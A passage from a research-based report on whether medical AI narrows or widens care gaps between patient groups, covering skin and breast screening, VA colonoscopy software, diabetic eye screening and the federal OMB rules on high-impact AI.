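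In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article about the experiment, Zewe says the AI reduced disparities, but the data are less conclusive. With the AI, the 95 percent confidence interval for the physicians' gap ran from about 2 points in favor of dark skin to nearly 8 points in favor of light skin, so the true gap could have disappeared or grown. The experiment also included 623 people without medical training, who had to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Their gap fell from 3.3 points to 1.7, with similar uncertainty.

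In the newer study, Xu and colleagues, who include Groh, attribute the different results to the accuracy of the AI. They write that the stronger AI in the 2024 experiment narrowed the primary care physicians' gap and only the weaker one widened it. The text of the 2024 article describes the widening but not the narrowing, so the evidence for this explanation is thin. It is mathematically plausible, though, because if an AI is nearly always right for both groups and clinicians nearly always follow it, accuracy for both groups will be close to 100 percent, which leaves little room for a gap. The strongest models of late 2026 might therefore widen gaps less often than these older ones did, provided that clinicians accept their correct answers equally often for every group.

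An experiment on chest pain found almost no change in the accuracy gap between patients. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 US physicians a video of an actor describing symptoms. Half saw a White man and half saw a Black woman, with the same script. The physicians answered four questions about the patient's care, got advice from GPT-4 and could then change their answers. Accuracy rose from 47 to 65 percent for the man and from 63 to 80 percent for the woman, so the gap went from 16 points to 15.

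In the study by Goh, Bunning and colleagues, the gap favored the Black woman. An earlier study with the same videos had found bias in physicians' answers, but the new study did not reproduce it. Goh, Bunning and colleagues think the physicians may have behaved differently because a researcher was watching. They conclude that the AI improved decisions without worsening bias, but with one case and 25 physicians per patient, they could easily have missed a moderate change in bias.

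#### Breast screening

Louis, Wakelin and colleagues (2026), in *Equitable impact of an AI-driven breast cancer screening workflow*, compared real patients' exams at 109 US sites before and after the sites introduced an AI (370,692 exams before and 208,891 after). The AI marked suspicious areas for the radiologist. If the AI rated a scan as suspicious but the radiologist decided not to call the woman back for more tests, a breast-imaging specialist also reviewed it. The first radiologist still made the final decision.

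Overall, detection rose from 4.6 to 5.6 cancers per 1,000 exams. The increases by group, with the ratio in the last column worked out from the other figures, were:

| | Extra cancers found per 1,000 exams | Relative increase in cancers found | Extra recalls per 1,000 exams | Extra recalls per extra cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 0.91 | 20.4% | 5.9 | 6 |
| Hispanic women | 0.73 | 21.8% | 9.9 | 14 |
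| White women | 1.23 | 21.8% | 4.8 | 4 |

The relative gains were almost equal, but White women gained most in absolute terms. Louis and colleagues reasonably attribute this to the lower incidence of breast cancer among Black and Hispanic women. Suppose the AI raises sensitivity from 70 to 85 percent for everyone. Radiologists would find 1.2 more cancers per 1,000 women in a group where 8 per 1,000 have cancer, and 0.75 more in a group where 5 do. However, the study did not establish that sensitivity rose equally, because a detection rate leaves out missed cancers.

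The recalls look less even, with about 14 extra recalls for each extra cancer found among Hispanic women, compared with about four among White women. These ratios are imprecise, and the differences in the AI's effect between racial groups were not statistically significant. Seven of the nine authors work for DeepHealth, which makes the AI. The study also compared two periods instead of assigning women at random, so other changes at the sites could have contributed to the results.

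A British study, *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*, used 306,839 past mammograms to simulate replacing one of two human readers with an AI. The results were no worse than those of two human readers, within the study's margin, for every age, breast-density and ethnic group. But because the simulation reused old readings, it can't show whether radiologists would have responded to the AI differently for different women.

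#### How little research there is

Researchers have studied clinicians working alone much more than clinicians working with AI. In *Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones*, Ding, Chin and colleagues (2026) found 16 studies that compared the accuracy of physicians or medical students on lighter and darker skin. *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions*, a review of skin-cancer AI, included only one test of dermatologists working with AI.

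One possible remedy is to tell reviewers about an AI's bias as they decide. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested this with 48 people making simulated parole decisions. Participants showed less ethnic and sex bias when they had balanced AI advice and a chart of the AI's supposed bias than when they decided alone. Adding the chart to the advice made only a marginal difference to fairness, and the researchers had generated its figures at random. The experiment does not show that clinicians would make good use of real figures.

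### Software that decides which cases a clinician sees

So far the clinician has reviewed every case. In a method called learning to defer, the software decides some cases and passes the rest to the clinician. Developers train one part of the system to make the diagnosis and another to estimate, for each case, whether the AI or the clinician is more likely to be right. If staff time is limited, the system can send her the cases where her expected advantage over the AI is greatest, up to the number she can handle.

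This could help a group for which the AI is less accurate, because more of its cases would go to a human. But that group would then depend more on the quality of the human review. Suppose a system handles 1,000 patients from each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the AI decides | 900, with 93% right | 700, with 90% right |
| Cases it passes to a clinician | 100 | 300 |
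| Overall accuracy if the clinician is right 85% of the time | 92.2% | 88.5% |
| Overall accuracy if she is rushed and right 70% of the time | 90.7% | 84.0% |

When the clinician has to rush, group A loses 1.5 points and group B loses 4.5, so the gap grows from 3.7 points to 6.7. The gap would also grow if the hospital gave the work to a less skilled reviewer. If group B's patients mostly used a small clinic with no specialist, their cases might go to a generalist while group A's went to an expert.

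The system can also overestimate a clinician's accuracy. If it estimates a primary care physician's accuracy mainly from cases on light skin, it will overestimate how well she does on dark skin and may send her cases that the AI would have got right. It can also keep cases that a clinician should review. If the AI is wrong but confident about one group's cases, perhaps because of past underdiagnosis, the system won't send them to a clinician who could correct the errors. All of these failures are possible, but it is unclear how often any of them happens in practice.

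The extra review in the breast-screening study avoided one of these problems because suspicious scans went to specialists whom the practices had chosen for their experience and performance. However, a woman whose cancer the AI rated as unsuspicious did not get this review. If the AI missed cancers more often in one group, a smaller share of that group's cancers would reach a specialist.

Developers can build fairness into the routing. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation* (Zhang, Masroor and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method by Madras and colleagues that penalizes a system during training if its false alarms or missed cases differ between groups. The method requires each patient's group when it is in use, and hospital records may not include that information.

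Zhang and colleagues instead train a separate model for each group, plus a component that uses the image to set how much weight each model and the clinician receive. The system uses patients' group membership only during training. They report a better balance of accuracy, fairness and clinician workload than methods that address fairness or routing alone. They tested the system on public image collections, not in clinics, so the results don't show how it would perform with a tired or overloaded reviewer.

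*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) acknowledges that its routing method has no explicit fairness constraint. It also warns that a system may refer too few cases to a human and leave people relying on an unreliable AI. A hospital buying such software would have to compare the share of cases it refers, and its accuracy on the cases it keeps, across patient groups.

### What a trial has to record

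To find out whether review narrows a gap, and why, a trial should record the clinician's first judgment, the AI's output, the clinician's final judgment and the patient's group. It also needs the true diagnosis, for example from a biopsy or later follow-up.

With only clinicians' final judgments, researchers can measure the gap patients experience but can't tell where it came from. If they also have the AI's outputs, they can calculate how often clinicians kept its right answers and corrected its wrong ones in each patient group. Clinicians' judgments from before they saw the AI's output show whether it changed their diagnoses. A clinician who reaches the right diagnosis after the AI gave the wrong one may have resisted bad advice, or may have been wrong at first and reconsidered.

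Few studies have all of this. The Turkish pneumothorax survey by Cırıl and colleagues recorded physicians' judgments before and after they saw the AI's output, but compared results by the physicians' job and experience and by type of case, not by patient group. The questions before and after the output also differed, so the answers are not directly comparable. In the US breast-screening study, radiologists saw the AI's marks from the start, so their own skill can't be separated from the AI's help.

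*Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review of skin-imaging methods, argues that tests should examine overrides and disagreements between clinician and AI, as well as accuracy with and without the software. It cites a survey of 37 studies of explainable AI for skin cancer, only three of which measured how the explanations affected people.

Such a trial also has to be large, since a small group will have few AI errors. Suppose it includes 1,000 patients from group A, with 100 AI errors, and 200 from group B, with 40. If clinicians correct 40 of group A's errors and 8 of group B's, the correction rates differ by 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 16 points either way. The margin would be wider if a few clinicians reviewed most of the cases. With two groups of equal size, detecting a 5-point change in the gap between them takes about four times as many patients as detecting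 a 5-point improvement in average accuracy.

Asking clinicians for a first judgment can change the result, because they may look harder than usual when they have to commit to an answer. Researchers can reduce this problem by randomly assigning some patients to care without the AI, comparing the gap in the two arms, and collecting first judgments from only a sample of clinicians. If the software also selects which cases clinicians review, researchers need to record who reviewed each case and how many other cases that person had to read that day.

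## Which patients get the tools and the follow-up care

An AI that is equally accurate for everyone can still help some patients far more than others. Patients benefit only if their hospital owns the device, they get the test, and a specialist has time to see them if the result is abnormal.

The best evidence comes from colonoscopy in VA hospitals and from eye screening for people with diabetes. Doctors can usually remove a growth during the colonoscopy in which they find it, so access depends largely on which hospitals have the software. Eye screening can take place at an ordinary clinic visit, but patients with abnormal results then need to see an eye doctor, who may be hours away or fully booked, and they often need an insurer to cover the care.

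### Colonoscopy software in VA hospitals

VA first bought computer-aided detection for colonoscopy in 2022 but could not afford to equip every medical center, according to MedPath's copy of the trial registration, *Computer Assisted Detection of Neoplasia During Colonoscopy Evaluation*. VA used the shortage to run an experiment, and Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2026) report the results of about 334,000 colonoscopies at 139 facilities in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*. Forty-two facilities received the device, Medtronic's GI Genius, between October 2022 and February 2023. The other 97 were controls, and each was randomly assigned a date to separate its "before" and "after" periods.

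VA chose the 42 facilities at random, with priority for those with low adenoma detection rates. The published study describes the random selection, and slides that Dominitz presented in 2025 describe the priority. The protocol, Dominitz, Gawron and McKee (2025), *Computer Assisted Detection of Neoplasia during Colonoscopy Evaluation (CADeNCE)*, explains how VA combined them. VA sorted its facilities into three bands by detection rate and put each band in random order. About half the facilities in the two lower bands got devices. VA then offered the remaining devices to randomly chosen facilities in the top band, so that each of its 18 regions had two or three equipped sites.

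VA chose at random among similar hospitals, but a hospital with a low detection rate was more likely to get the software. VA also asked the heads of the endoscopy sections whether they were interested, so staff at the chosen hospitals may have been slightly more interested in the software than average. VA did not require doctors to use the software.

| | Detection rate before | Detection rate after | Change (points) |
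|---|---|---|---|
| 42 facilities with devices | 50.7% of 71,594 colonoscopies | 54.9% of 35,399 | +4.2 |
| 97 control facilities | 51.8% of 151,792 colonoscopies | 51.1% of 75,415 | −0.7 |

Adenoma detection rose by 4.2 percentage points at the equipped facilities and fell by 0.7 points at the control facilities, so the rise alone probably understates the effect. The difference between the two changes is 4.9 points, meaning that doctors found at least one adenoma in about one more patient out of every 20.

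Dominitz and colleagues also adjusted for differences between patients, doctors and facilities, and found an odds ratio of 1.22 (95 percent confidence interval, 1.15 to 1.28). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a detection rate of 51.1 percent gives odds of 51.1/48.9, or about 1.045. Multiplying by 1.22 gives 1.275, which corresponds to a detection rate of 56.0 percent, again 4.9 points higher. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes this as a 22 percent higher likelihood of finding an adenoma, but the odds rose by 22 percent and the likelihood by only about 10 percent.

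#### Who benefited

The benefit was similar for men and women, across racial and ethnic groups, and for rural and urban veterans. It differed only by age, with older patients benefiting slightly more.

For women, the evidence is weaker than the size of the study suggests. If women had 9 percent of the colonoscopies, matching their share of VA's patients, the estimated benefit for them would have a margin of error of at least 2.5 points either way. The study could easily have missed a benefit that was a third smaller for women than for men. The finding about rural veterans is stronger, but it covers only those who had a colonoscopy at a VA facility and does not show whether rural veterans were less likely to have one.

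Doctors who started with low adenoma detection rates improved about as much as those who started with high ones, though Dominitz had expected the weaker performers to gain most. Among doctors who had been finding adenomas in fewer than 40 percent of patients, 55 percent reached that benchmark after their facility got the device, compared with 20 percent at control facilities.

Because the benefit didn't depend on the starting detection rate, the gap between hospitals depended on where VA put the devices. Suppose one hospital finds adenomas in 40 percent of its patients, a similar hospital finds them in 60 percent, and the device adds 5 points. The 20-point gap shrinks to 15 if only the first hospital has the device and grows to 25 if only the second does. VA's priority for low-detection facilities was therefore a good way to distribute a limited supply. Once both hospitals have the device,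 the gap returns to 20 points, though patients at both are better off.

#### The decision to equip every unit

VA has since bought devices for all its facilities. Dominitz told GI & Hepatology News that VA based the decision on these results and a survey of doctors. According to the summary of his 2025 slides, 385 devices had gone to 153 facilities. VA has about 155 endoscopy units, which perform about 240,000 colonoscopies a year. If the 4.9-point gain held everywhere, the software would help doctors find adenomas in nearly 12,000 more veterans a year.

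The survey covered 124 doctors who had used the device. Nearly 78 percent liked it, and about three-quarters used it in more than 80 percent of their screening and surveillance colonoscopies. Half thought it raised too many false alarms. A quarter worried about relying on it too much, which is reasonable given the evidence from Poland on the loss of unaided skill. Forty percent had noticed no effect on their own detection rate (Calafiore, 2026, *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*), though one extra patient in 20 would be hard for any individual doctor to notice.

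The false alarms don't seem to have led to many unnecessary tissue samples. After adjustment, doctors removed harmless tissue about as often with the device as without it. In about 13,000 procedures with timing data, they also took no longer to withdraw the camera, which is when they do most of the searching.

The study can't show whether fewer veterans will get cancer. Doctors with higher detection rates have fewer patients who later die of colorectal cancer, but software might raise the rate mainly by finding tiny growths that would never have become dangerous. VA had no data on the size of the growths or on how many were advanced, and detection of cancers already present did not change significantly. *Effectiveness of the GI Genius Computer-Aided Detection System Versus Standard Colonoscopy* (Sattar, Sattar and colleagues, 2025) pooled seven randomized trials of the same device. The device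 raised the chance of finding any adenoma by 12 percent but made no clear difference to advanced adenomas, which three of the trials measured (a 1 percent increase, with a confidence interval from a 10 percent decrease to a 13 percent increase). Dominitz points to other research in which this kind of software increased detection of advanced growths. A large European trial now tracking cancer cases and deaths may answer the question.

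VA also had no record of whether the doctor had switched the device on for each colonoscopy, so the 4.9 points are the effect of having the device in the building. The effect of using it is probably somewhat larger. VA has since added device use to the software its doctors use to document these procedures, so it could now check whether they use the device less often for women or at small rural units.

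### Diabetic eye exams at the primary care visit

Diabetes can damage the retina for years before a patient notices anything, so guidelines recommend a yearly eye exam for adults with the disease. Many don't get one, because it usually means another appointment elsewhere. With IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, a staff member photographs the retina during an ordinary visit, and the software gives a result before the patient leaves.

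In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) report a randomized trial of 164 people with diabetes aged 8 to 21. Half had an AI eye exam at their diabetes clinic. The others got a referral to an eye doctor and education about why the exam mattered. Within six months, all 81 people in the AI group had completed an exam, compared with 18 of 82 (22 percent) in the other group.

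The 100 percent figure results partly from the study's design, since everyone in the AI group was already at the clinic and had agreed to take part. But testing patients while they are at the clinic is also the method's advantage, because they have no second appointment to miss. This matters most to patients whom the usual system has failed. Thirty-five participants had never had an eye exam. Of those, 22 were Black, compared with 36 of the other 129.

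The software flagged 25 of the 81, and 16 of them (64 percent) then saw an eye doctor. Wolf and colleagues compare this with 22 percent in the control group, but the comparison is not quite fair because the 25 had just learned that they might have eye disease, while the control group knew only that they were due for a check. The nine who did not go were more often Black or on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, but nine people are too few to establish a pattern.

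#### Results in a large health system

Johns Hopkins Medicine began installing the same software in some of its primary care clinics in 2020. *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity* (Huang, Channa and colleagues, 2024) compared those clinics with the others, using records of more than 17,000 adults with diabetes in each of 2019 and 2021. The share of patients tested rose from 46.1 to 54.5 percent at clinics that got the software and stayed at about 40 percent elsewhere. After adjustment, the share rose 7.6 percentage points more at the clinics that got the software than at the others.

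| Patients | Tested at AI clinics, 2019 | Tested at AI clinics, 2021 | Estimated change at AI clinics (points) | Estimated change at other clinics (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 45.5% | 57.4% | +12.2 | −0.6 |
| White | 45.7% | 51.0% | +5.8 | +0.3 |
| Asian | 61.1% | 60.9% | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Hispanic | 46.8% | 49.1% | +2.7 | +3.8 |
| On Medicaid | 30.2% | 43.8% | +13.7 | −4.9 |
| Prefer a language other than English | 45.5% | 47.7% | +2.8 | +0.7 |

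The gains for Black patients and those on Medicaid are large. The gap between Asian and Black patients also fell from 15.6 points to 3.5, as Huang and colleagues emphasize. But Black and White patients at these clinics had almost identical rates to begin with, so the AI did not close a gap between them. By 2021 Black patients were 6 points ahead of White patients.

Hispanic patients and those who prefer a language other than English gained little, if anything. The AI clinics had fewer than 160 patients in each of these groups in either year, so the true changes could be much larger or smaller. Still, a clinic would do well to check whether staff offer the test in a language the patient understands. Almost all the patients lived in or near a city, so the study provides almost no evidence about rural clinics.

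Where Johns Hopkins put the software also mattered. In 2019, 39.5 percent of patients at the clinics that later got the software lived in the most deprived quarter of US neighborhoods, compared with 19.7 percent at the other clinics. If the health system had started with its wealthier clinics, the software would probably have widened the difference in testing between rich and poor neighborhoods, even with the same accuracy.

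Location probably also explains much of a more recent result. *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (2026) examined 3,745 Johns Hopkins patients whom either a primary care provider or the AI had referred to the system's eye institute. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Assisted Diagnostic Tool Shown to Reduce Eye Care Disparities* (2026) presents the main finding as a higher referral rate for African American patients with the AI, 64.9 percent against 44.4 percent. Because everyone in the study had a referral, these figures are more likely the African American share of each group. The AI group came from clinics where more of the patients were Black.

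The researchers' analysis still showed a smaller difference, with patients who came through the AI 15 percent more likely to be African American. The study found no difference for Medicaid, but this is weak evidence because, by the same reading, only about three of the 393 patients in the AI group had Medicaid. All three of these studies share an author, Michael Abramoff, who is an investor in and a director of Digital Diagnostics, the company that makes the software.

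Clinics also need to afford the camera. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a version adapted to a cheaper handheld camera that many clinics already own. This version met its accuracy targets in 626 people, 46 percent of them Hispanic and 17 percent Black, and the researchers found no bias by race, ethnicity or sex. It could allow more clinics to offer the test, but it would not shorten the distance patients travel to see an eye doctor.

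### After an abnormal result

*Factors associated with loss to follow-up after point-of-care diabetic retinopathy examination* (Bonilla-Escobar, Atta and colleagues, 2026) tracked patients of 75 primary care clinics in Pennsylvania, 35 of which had retinal cameras. Ophthalmologists, not AI, read the images. Of 3,121 exams that led to a recommendation to see an eye doctor, 32.3 percent were followed by a recorded visit within six months. The true figure may be higher because the researchers could not see every visit outside their own health system.

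Follow-up rates were almost identical for Black and White patients (32.2 and 32.1 percent). The rate was somewhat lower for patients on Medicaid than for those with commercial insurance (28.6 and 33.0 percent), but that difference could be due to chance. The program had little measurable inequality between these groups because most patients in every group had no recorded follow-up visit. Even among patients with the most advanced form of the disease, fewer than half had one.

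Suppose 55 percent of people with diabetic eye disease are tested, the software detects 87 percent of those cases, and 32 percent of the people it flags see an eye doctor. Only about 15 percent of those with the disease would then reach care through screening (0.55 × 0.87 × 0.32). Perfect software would raise this to 18 percent, while doubling the follow-up rate would raise it to 31 percent. The inputs come from different places, so the results aren't an estimate for any one clinic, but a hospital with similar figures should spend any additional money on follow-up rather than on a better algorithm.

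Patients seem more likely to go for follow-up care when they hear back quickly. In Pennsylvania, patients whom staff contacted within 30 days were more likely to see an eye doctor than those nobody contacted, while contact after 31 to 60 days made no clear difference. Staff may have reached the more reliable patients first, so this doesn't prove that faster contact works. A randomized trial in Rwanda, described in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, is better evidence. In that trial, 275 patients with abnormal images got either an immediate AI result or a later one from a human grader. Of those who got the immediate result, 51.5 percent went for referral care, compared with 39.6 percent of the others.

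That is a gain of 12 points, but nearly half of the patients with an immediate result still didn't go. In the United States, distance and cost are likely obstacles. Federally qualified health centers treat many patients without insurance or reliable transportation, and fewer than a third of the centers offer eye care on site, according to *Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Among Federally Qualified Health Center Patients Using Point-of-Care AI*, the protocol for a trial of AI screening at such centers.

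### The Indian Health Service's eye program

The Indian Health Service (IHS) has put retinal cameras in primary care clinics since 2000, long before AI could read the images. American Indians and Alaska Natives have more than twice the diabetes rate of the general population, and only about half of those with diabetes get the recommended yearly eye exam, according to the agency's *IHS-Joslin Vision Network Teleophthalmology Program*. The program photographs patients' eyes during primary care visits and sends the images to a reading center in Phoenix. An older agency account, *Healthy Vision Month*, put its reach at about 100 sites in 25 states.

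Indian Health Service's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the image readers as licensed optometrists or ophthalmologists with special certification. HHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (January 2026) explains how the system handles images and does not mention AI, which is consistent with the agency's notice that it uses AI only for administration. The program therefore appears not to use AI. Adding AI informally would also be hard, because the agency does not let local eye doctors diagnose from the images. It has tested its process against the standard photographic method and regards any outside reading technology as invalidating that process.

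It is unclear how much AI would add here. The trial by Wolf and colleagues compared AI with a referral to an eye doctor, but the IHS program already takes the photograph at the primary care visit. AI could give the result while the patient is still in the room. The Rwandan trial suggests that this would bring more people in for treatment, but a phone call from Phoenix the next day might have much of the same benefit.

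Any IHS, Tribal or urban Indian clinic can apply for a camera. The program pays for the equipment, support and image reading. The clinic provides a room and pays the salary of the person who takes the pictures, as well as their travel to Phoenix for training. An existing clerk can learn the work in two days, and it takes about an hour a day for every 600 patients with diabetes. The agency considers a clinic's interest and capacity as well as public health need when choosing sites, so a clinic too short-staffed to spare a clerk may miss out even if its patients need the exams most.

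### When referrals double and the specialist's time does not

Suppose a rural clinic and a city clinic each have 1,000 patients with diabetes, 100 of whom have eye disease that needs a specialist. Each clinic screens 400 patients a year with a test that has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90 percent. The test flags 36 of the 40 screened patients who have the disease and 36 of the 360 who don't. Each clinic therefore refers 72 patients a year and has a specialist who can see 72.

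Both clinics then install an AI camera that is exactly as accurate as the old test but lets them screen 800 patients. Referrals double to 144. The city clinic's specialist adds appointments to match, but the rural clinic's visiting specialist still has time for only six referred patients a month.

| Per year | Either clinic before | City clinic after | Rural clinic after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients screened | 400 | 800 | 800 |
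| Referred, with the disease | 36 | 72 | 72 |
| Referred, without the disease | 36 | 72 | 72 |
| Specialist appointments | 72 | 144 | 72 |
| Patients with the disease who are seen | 36 | 72 | 36 |

If the rural specialist sees people in the order they were referred, about half of her 72 patients have the disease. Screenings have doubled, but she sees no more sick patients than before, and by the end of the year 72 people are waiting, a full year's worth of appointments. The two clinics had identical results before the AI arrived, but the city clinic now gets twice as many sick patients to a specialist. A report on screening rates or on the AI's accuracy would show no difference between them.

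The queue would be shorter in practice because many people never make the appointment. But those who drop out are likely to include patients who can't get a ride, whether or not they have the disease.

The rural clinic could recover much of the benefit by having someone check the AI's positive results before booking anyone. Suppose a remote eye doctor reviews the 144 flagged photographs, clears 60 of the 72 false alarms and wrongly clears two people who have the disease. That leaves 82 referrals, 70 of them correct. With the same 72 appointments, the specialist would see about 61 people with the disease instead of 36. False alarms can make up a large share of positive results. In the trial by Wolf and colleagues, about 15 of the 25 young people the software flagged had no eye disease, judging by a retina specialist's review of the images.

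Screening can also free up specialists' time. The IHS argues that its program makes eye clinics more efficient because photographs replace many routine exams of healthy eyes, leaving time for the smaller number of people with serious disease. If the rural specialist had also been doing 150 routine diabetic exams a year, and photographs replaced half of them, she would have time for all 144 referrals. This works only if the clinic cancels those routine exams, and it helps little where half the patients were never getting an exam.

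Another option is to test low-risk patients less often. *Incidence and Progression of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Fonda, Bursell and colleagues, 2023) examined records of 8,374 patients in the IHS program. Of those with no eye disease in 2015, 18 percent had developed it by their later exam, between 2016 and 2019. Fonda and colleagues think longer intervals between exams could be safe for patients with no disease or only mild disease, provided they still come back. Testing healthy people less often would mean fewer false alarms, but a patient who sees a doctor only every few years and misses one exam could go a very long time before the next.

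## The federal policy on high-impact AI

A hospital has to measure gaps in accuracy and follow-up care before it can correct them. Federal agencies' main rules on testing and monitoring AI come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies operate. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), dated April 3, 2025, replaced a 2024 memorandum, M-24-10, which had required agencies to check whether some kinds of AI were less accurate for some groups of people than for others.

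M-25-21 covers AI that agencies use or have others use on their behalf, so it applies to a VA hospital but not to a private hospital that treats a Medicare patient. OMB states that the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a veteran probably could not sue VA solely for skipping a required step.

### How a use of AI becomes high-impact

An agency first has to decide whether a use of AI is high-impact. A use is high-impact if the AI's output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include human health and safety, civil rights, and access to critical government services. The memorandum's seven safeguards apply only to high-impact uses.

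OMB presumes that some uses of AI are high-impact. In health care, these include the medically relevant functions of medical devices, the allocation of care under public insurance, and patient diagnosis, risk assessment or treatment. Software that marks growths during a colonoscopy falls under medical devices, and REACH VET, VA's suicide-risk score, falls under risk assessment.

To overcome the presumption that a use of AI is high-impact, an "appropriate agency official" must notify the agency's Chief AI Officer in writing that the use does not meet the definition. The Chief AI Officer can reverse that decision at any time and must show it to OMB on request. The agency must also publish a summary of each determination and the reason for it.

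A clinician's check of the output does not by itself exempt an AI tool from the high-impact category, because OMB writes that a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight." But under a footnote to the preceding sentence in OMB's policy, AI can be part of a decision in one of the presumed categories without being high-impact if its output does not actually serve as a principal basis for the decision.

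### The seven minimum practices

For high-impact AI, an agency must:

1. Test the AI before deployment, in a way that reflects the results it expects in real use. If the agency can't get the software's code or data, it can query the software and study the answers, or give the vendor test cases to run.
2. Complete an impact assessment of the AI's purpose, data, costs and potential effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone at the agency who did not help develop the AI reviews the assessment, and an official signs it to accept the risk.
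3. Monitor the AI's performance and any adverse effects after deployment.
4. Train operators "to interpret and act on the AI's output and manage associated risks."
5. Ensure "human oversight, intervention, and accountability suitable for high-impact use cases," with a fail-safe, when practicable, that "minimizes the risk of significant harm."
6. Give people affected by AI-enabled decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.
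7. Let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

The memorandum does not define "suitable" oversight. A radiologist who reads the whole scan before seeing the AI's marks and one who looks only at the marked areas could both satisfy the fifth practice, though the first is far more likely to find a tumor the AI missed. OMB does not ask agencies to record how often clinicians override the AI or how often those overrides are correct. The training requirement is also vague. In the Pakistani trial, 20 hours of training did not stop physicians from following wrong advice, so an agency could meet this requirement and still have clinicians who miss many of the AI's errors.

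The fail-safe could do more for patients than either of these, at least with some tools. For example, the man with a brain bleed waits an extra 100 minutes because triage software ranked his scan too low. If the hospital required a radiologist to read every head scan within an hour of arrival, whatever its ranking, it would limit the harm from such errors even if no one noticed them.

### Pilots, waivers and the duty to stop

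Agencies had a year, until April 3, 2026, to document that they had put the seven practices in place. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must "safely discontinue" it. OMB also tells agencies to stop using a high-impact AI if they can't adequately reduce its risks.

Pilots are exempt from the seven practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer has certified them. The agency should still apply the practices where practicable, and people who interact with the AI should be able to opt in or out when possible. OMB sets no maximum number of patients or months. A pilot at one clinic clearly qualifies, but it is less clear how many hospitals an agency could add before losing the exemption.

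The Chief AI Officer can also waive one or more of the practices for a particular tool. To do so, the officer must find in writing, based on a risk assessment of that tool, that the practice would increase risks overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this decision, and must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year.

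A determination that a tool is not high-impact exempts it from all seven practices and is easier to obtain than a waiver, because it doesn't require a formal risk assessment or yearly renewal and a lower-ranking official can make it. Agencies therefore have a reason to dispute the high-impact label instead of asking for a waiver, and the public record is consistent with their doing so. The government's 2025 inventory lists 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact but then determined were not, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Waivers are very rare. FedScoop looked for them in April 2026, and its *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* gives only one example, a document-search tool at a national laboratory. Many of the 110 determinations may be correct, since a tool can relate to health care without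 affecting anyone's care.

### What OMB changed in 2025

M-25-21 addresses unequal treatment mainly through the impact assessment and later monitoring. The assessment must describe, when applicable, what information the AI's data contain about legally protected classes, such as race or sex. It must also cover potential effects on civil rights and any plans to reduce expected harms such as unlawful discrimination. After deployment, the agency must look for adverse effects, including possible violations of civil-rights law.

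None of this expressly requires an agency to compare the AI's accuracy across groups. An agency could report that 6 percent of the patients in the training data were women without testing whether the AI misses disease more often in women.

The earlier memorandum, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), did require that comparison for some AI. It used the same "principal basis" test but had two categories, safety-impacting and rights-impacting. AI in both categories had to meet a common set of practices, and rights-impacting AI had to meet further ones on equity and discrimination.

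| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can overcome the presumption | Only the Chief AI Officer, after a documented risk assessment and with a report to OMB within 30 days | An appropriate official, by written notice to the Chief AI Officer |
| Accuracy by group | Test for significant disparities across demographic groups* | No separate duty |
| Data that could stand in for race, sex or another protected trait | Assess whether the AI could use them* | No separate duty |
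| Disparities to correct | Those that lead to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias, or that decrease equity* | Describe any planned steps against expected harms, such as unlawful discrimination |
| Testing after deployment | At least once a year and after major changes | Periodic, where feasible |
| Operator training | Names automation bias as a problem to combat | Refers only to "associated risks" |

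*Rights-impacting AI only.

The 2024 memorandum also required agencies to consult communities affected by rights-impacting AI, notify people about adverse decisions and let them opt out where practicable. If an agency could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using the AI for its decisions.

Patients may have lost less than it appears. The equity duties never applied to a diagnostic tool that an agency classed only as safety-impacting. The duties also had little time to work, because agencies had until December 1, 2024 to comply and OMB replaced the memorandum four months later. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group that has criticized how agencies apply the new policy, told FedScoop that the policy kept a significant number of the old practices.

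#### The case for the simpler rule

Using one category instead of two simplifies agencies' internal assessments and concentrates attention on systems with significant consequences, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, a legal analysis of the change. Excessive caution can also hold back useful software. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), based on interviews with technologists from eight agencies, names a culture of risk aversion as one of the barriers to adoption.

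Delays in medicine can harm patients. Results from VA hospitals suggest that colonoscopy software helps doctors find growths in nearly 12,000 more veterans a year. If so, holding the software back for six months of extra paperwork would mean that about 6,000 veterans wait longer to have their growths found. Some of that paperwork may still be justified, but each form has to prevent enough harm to outweigh the delay.

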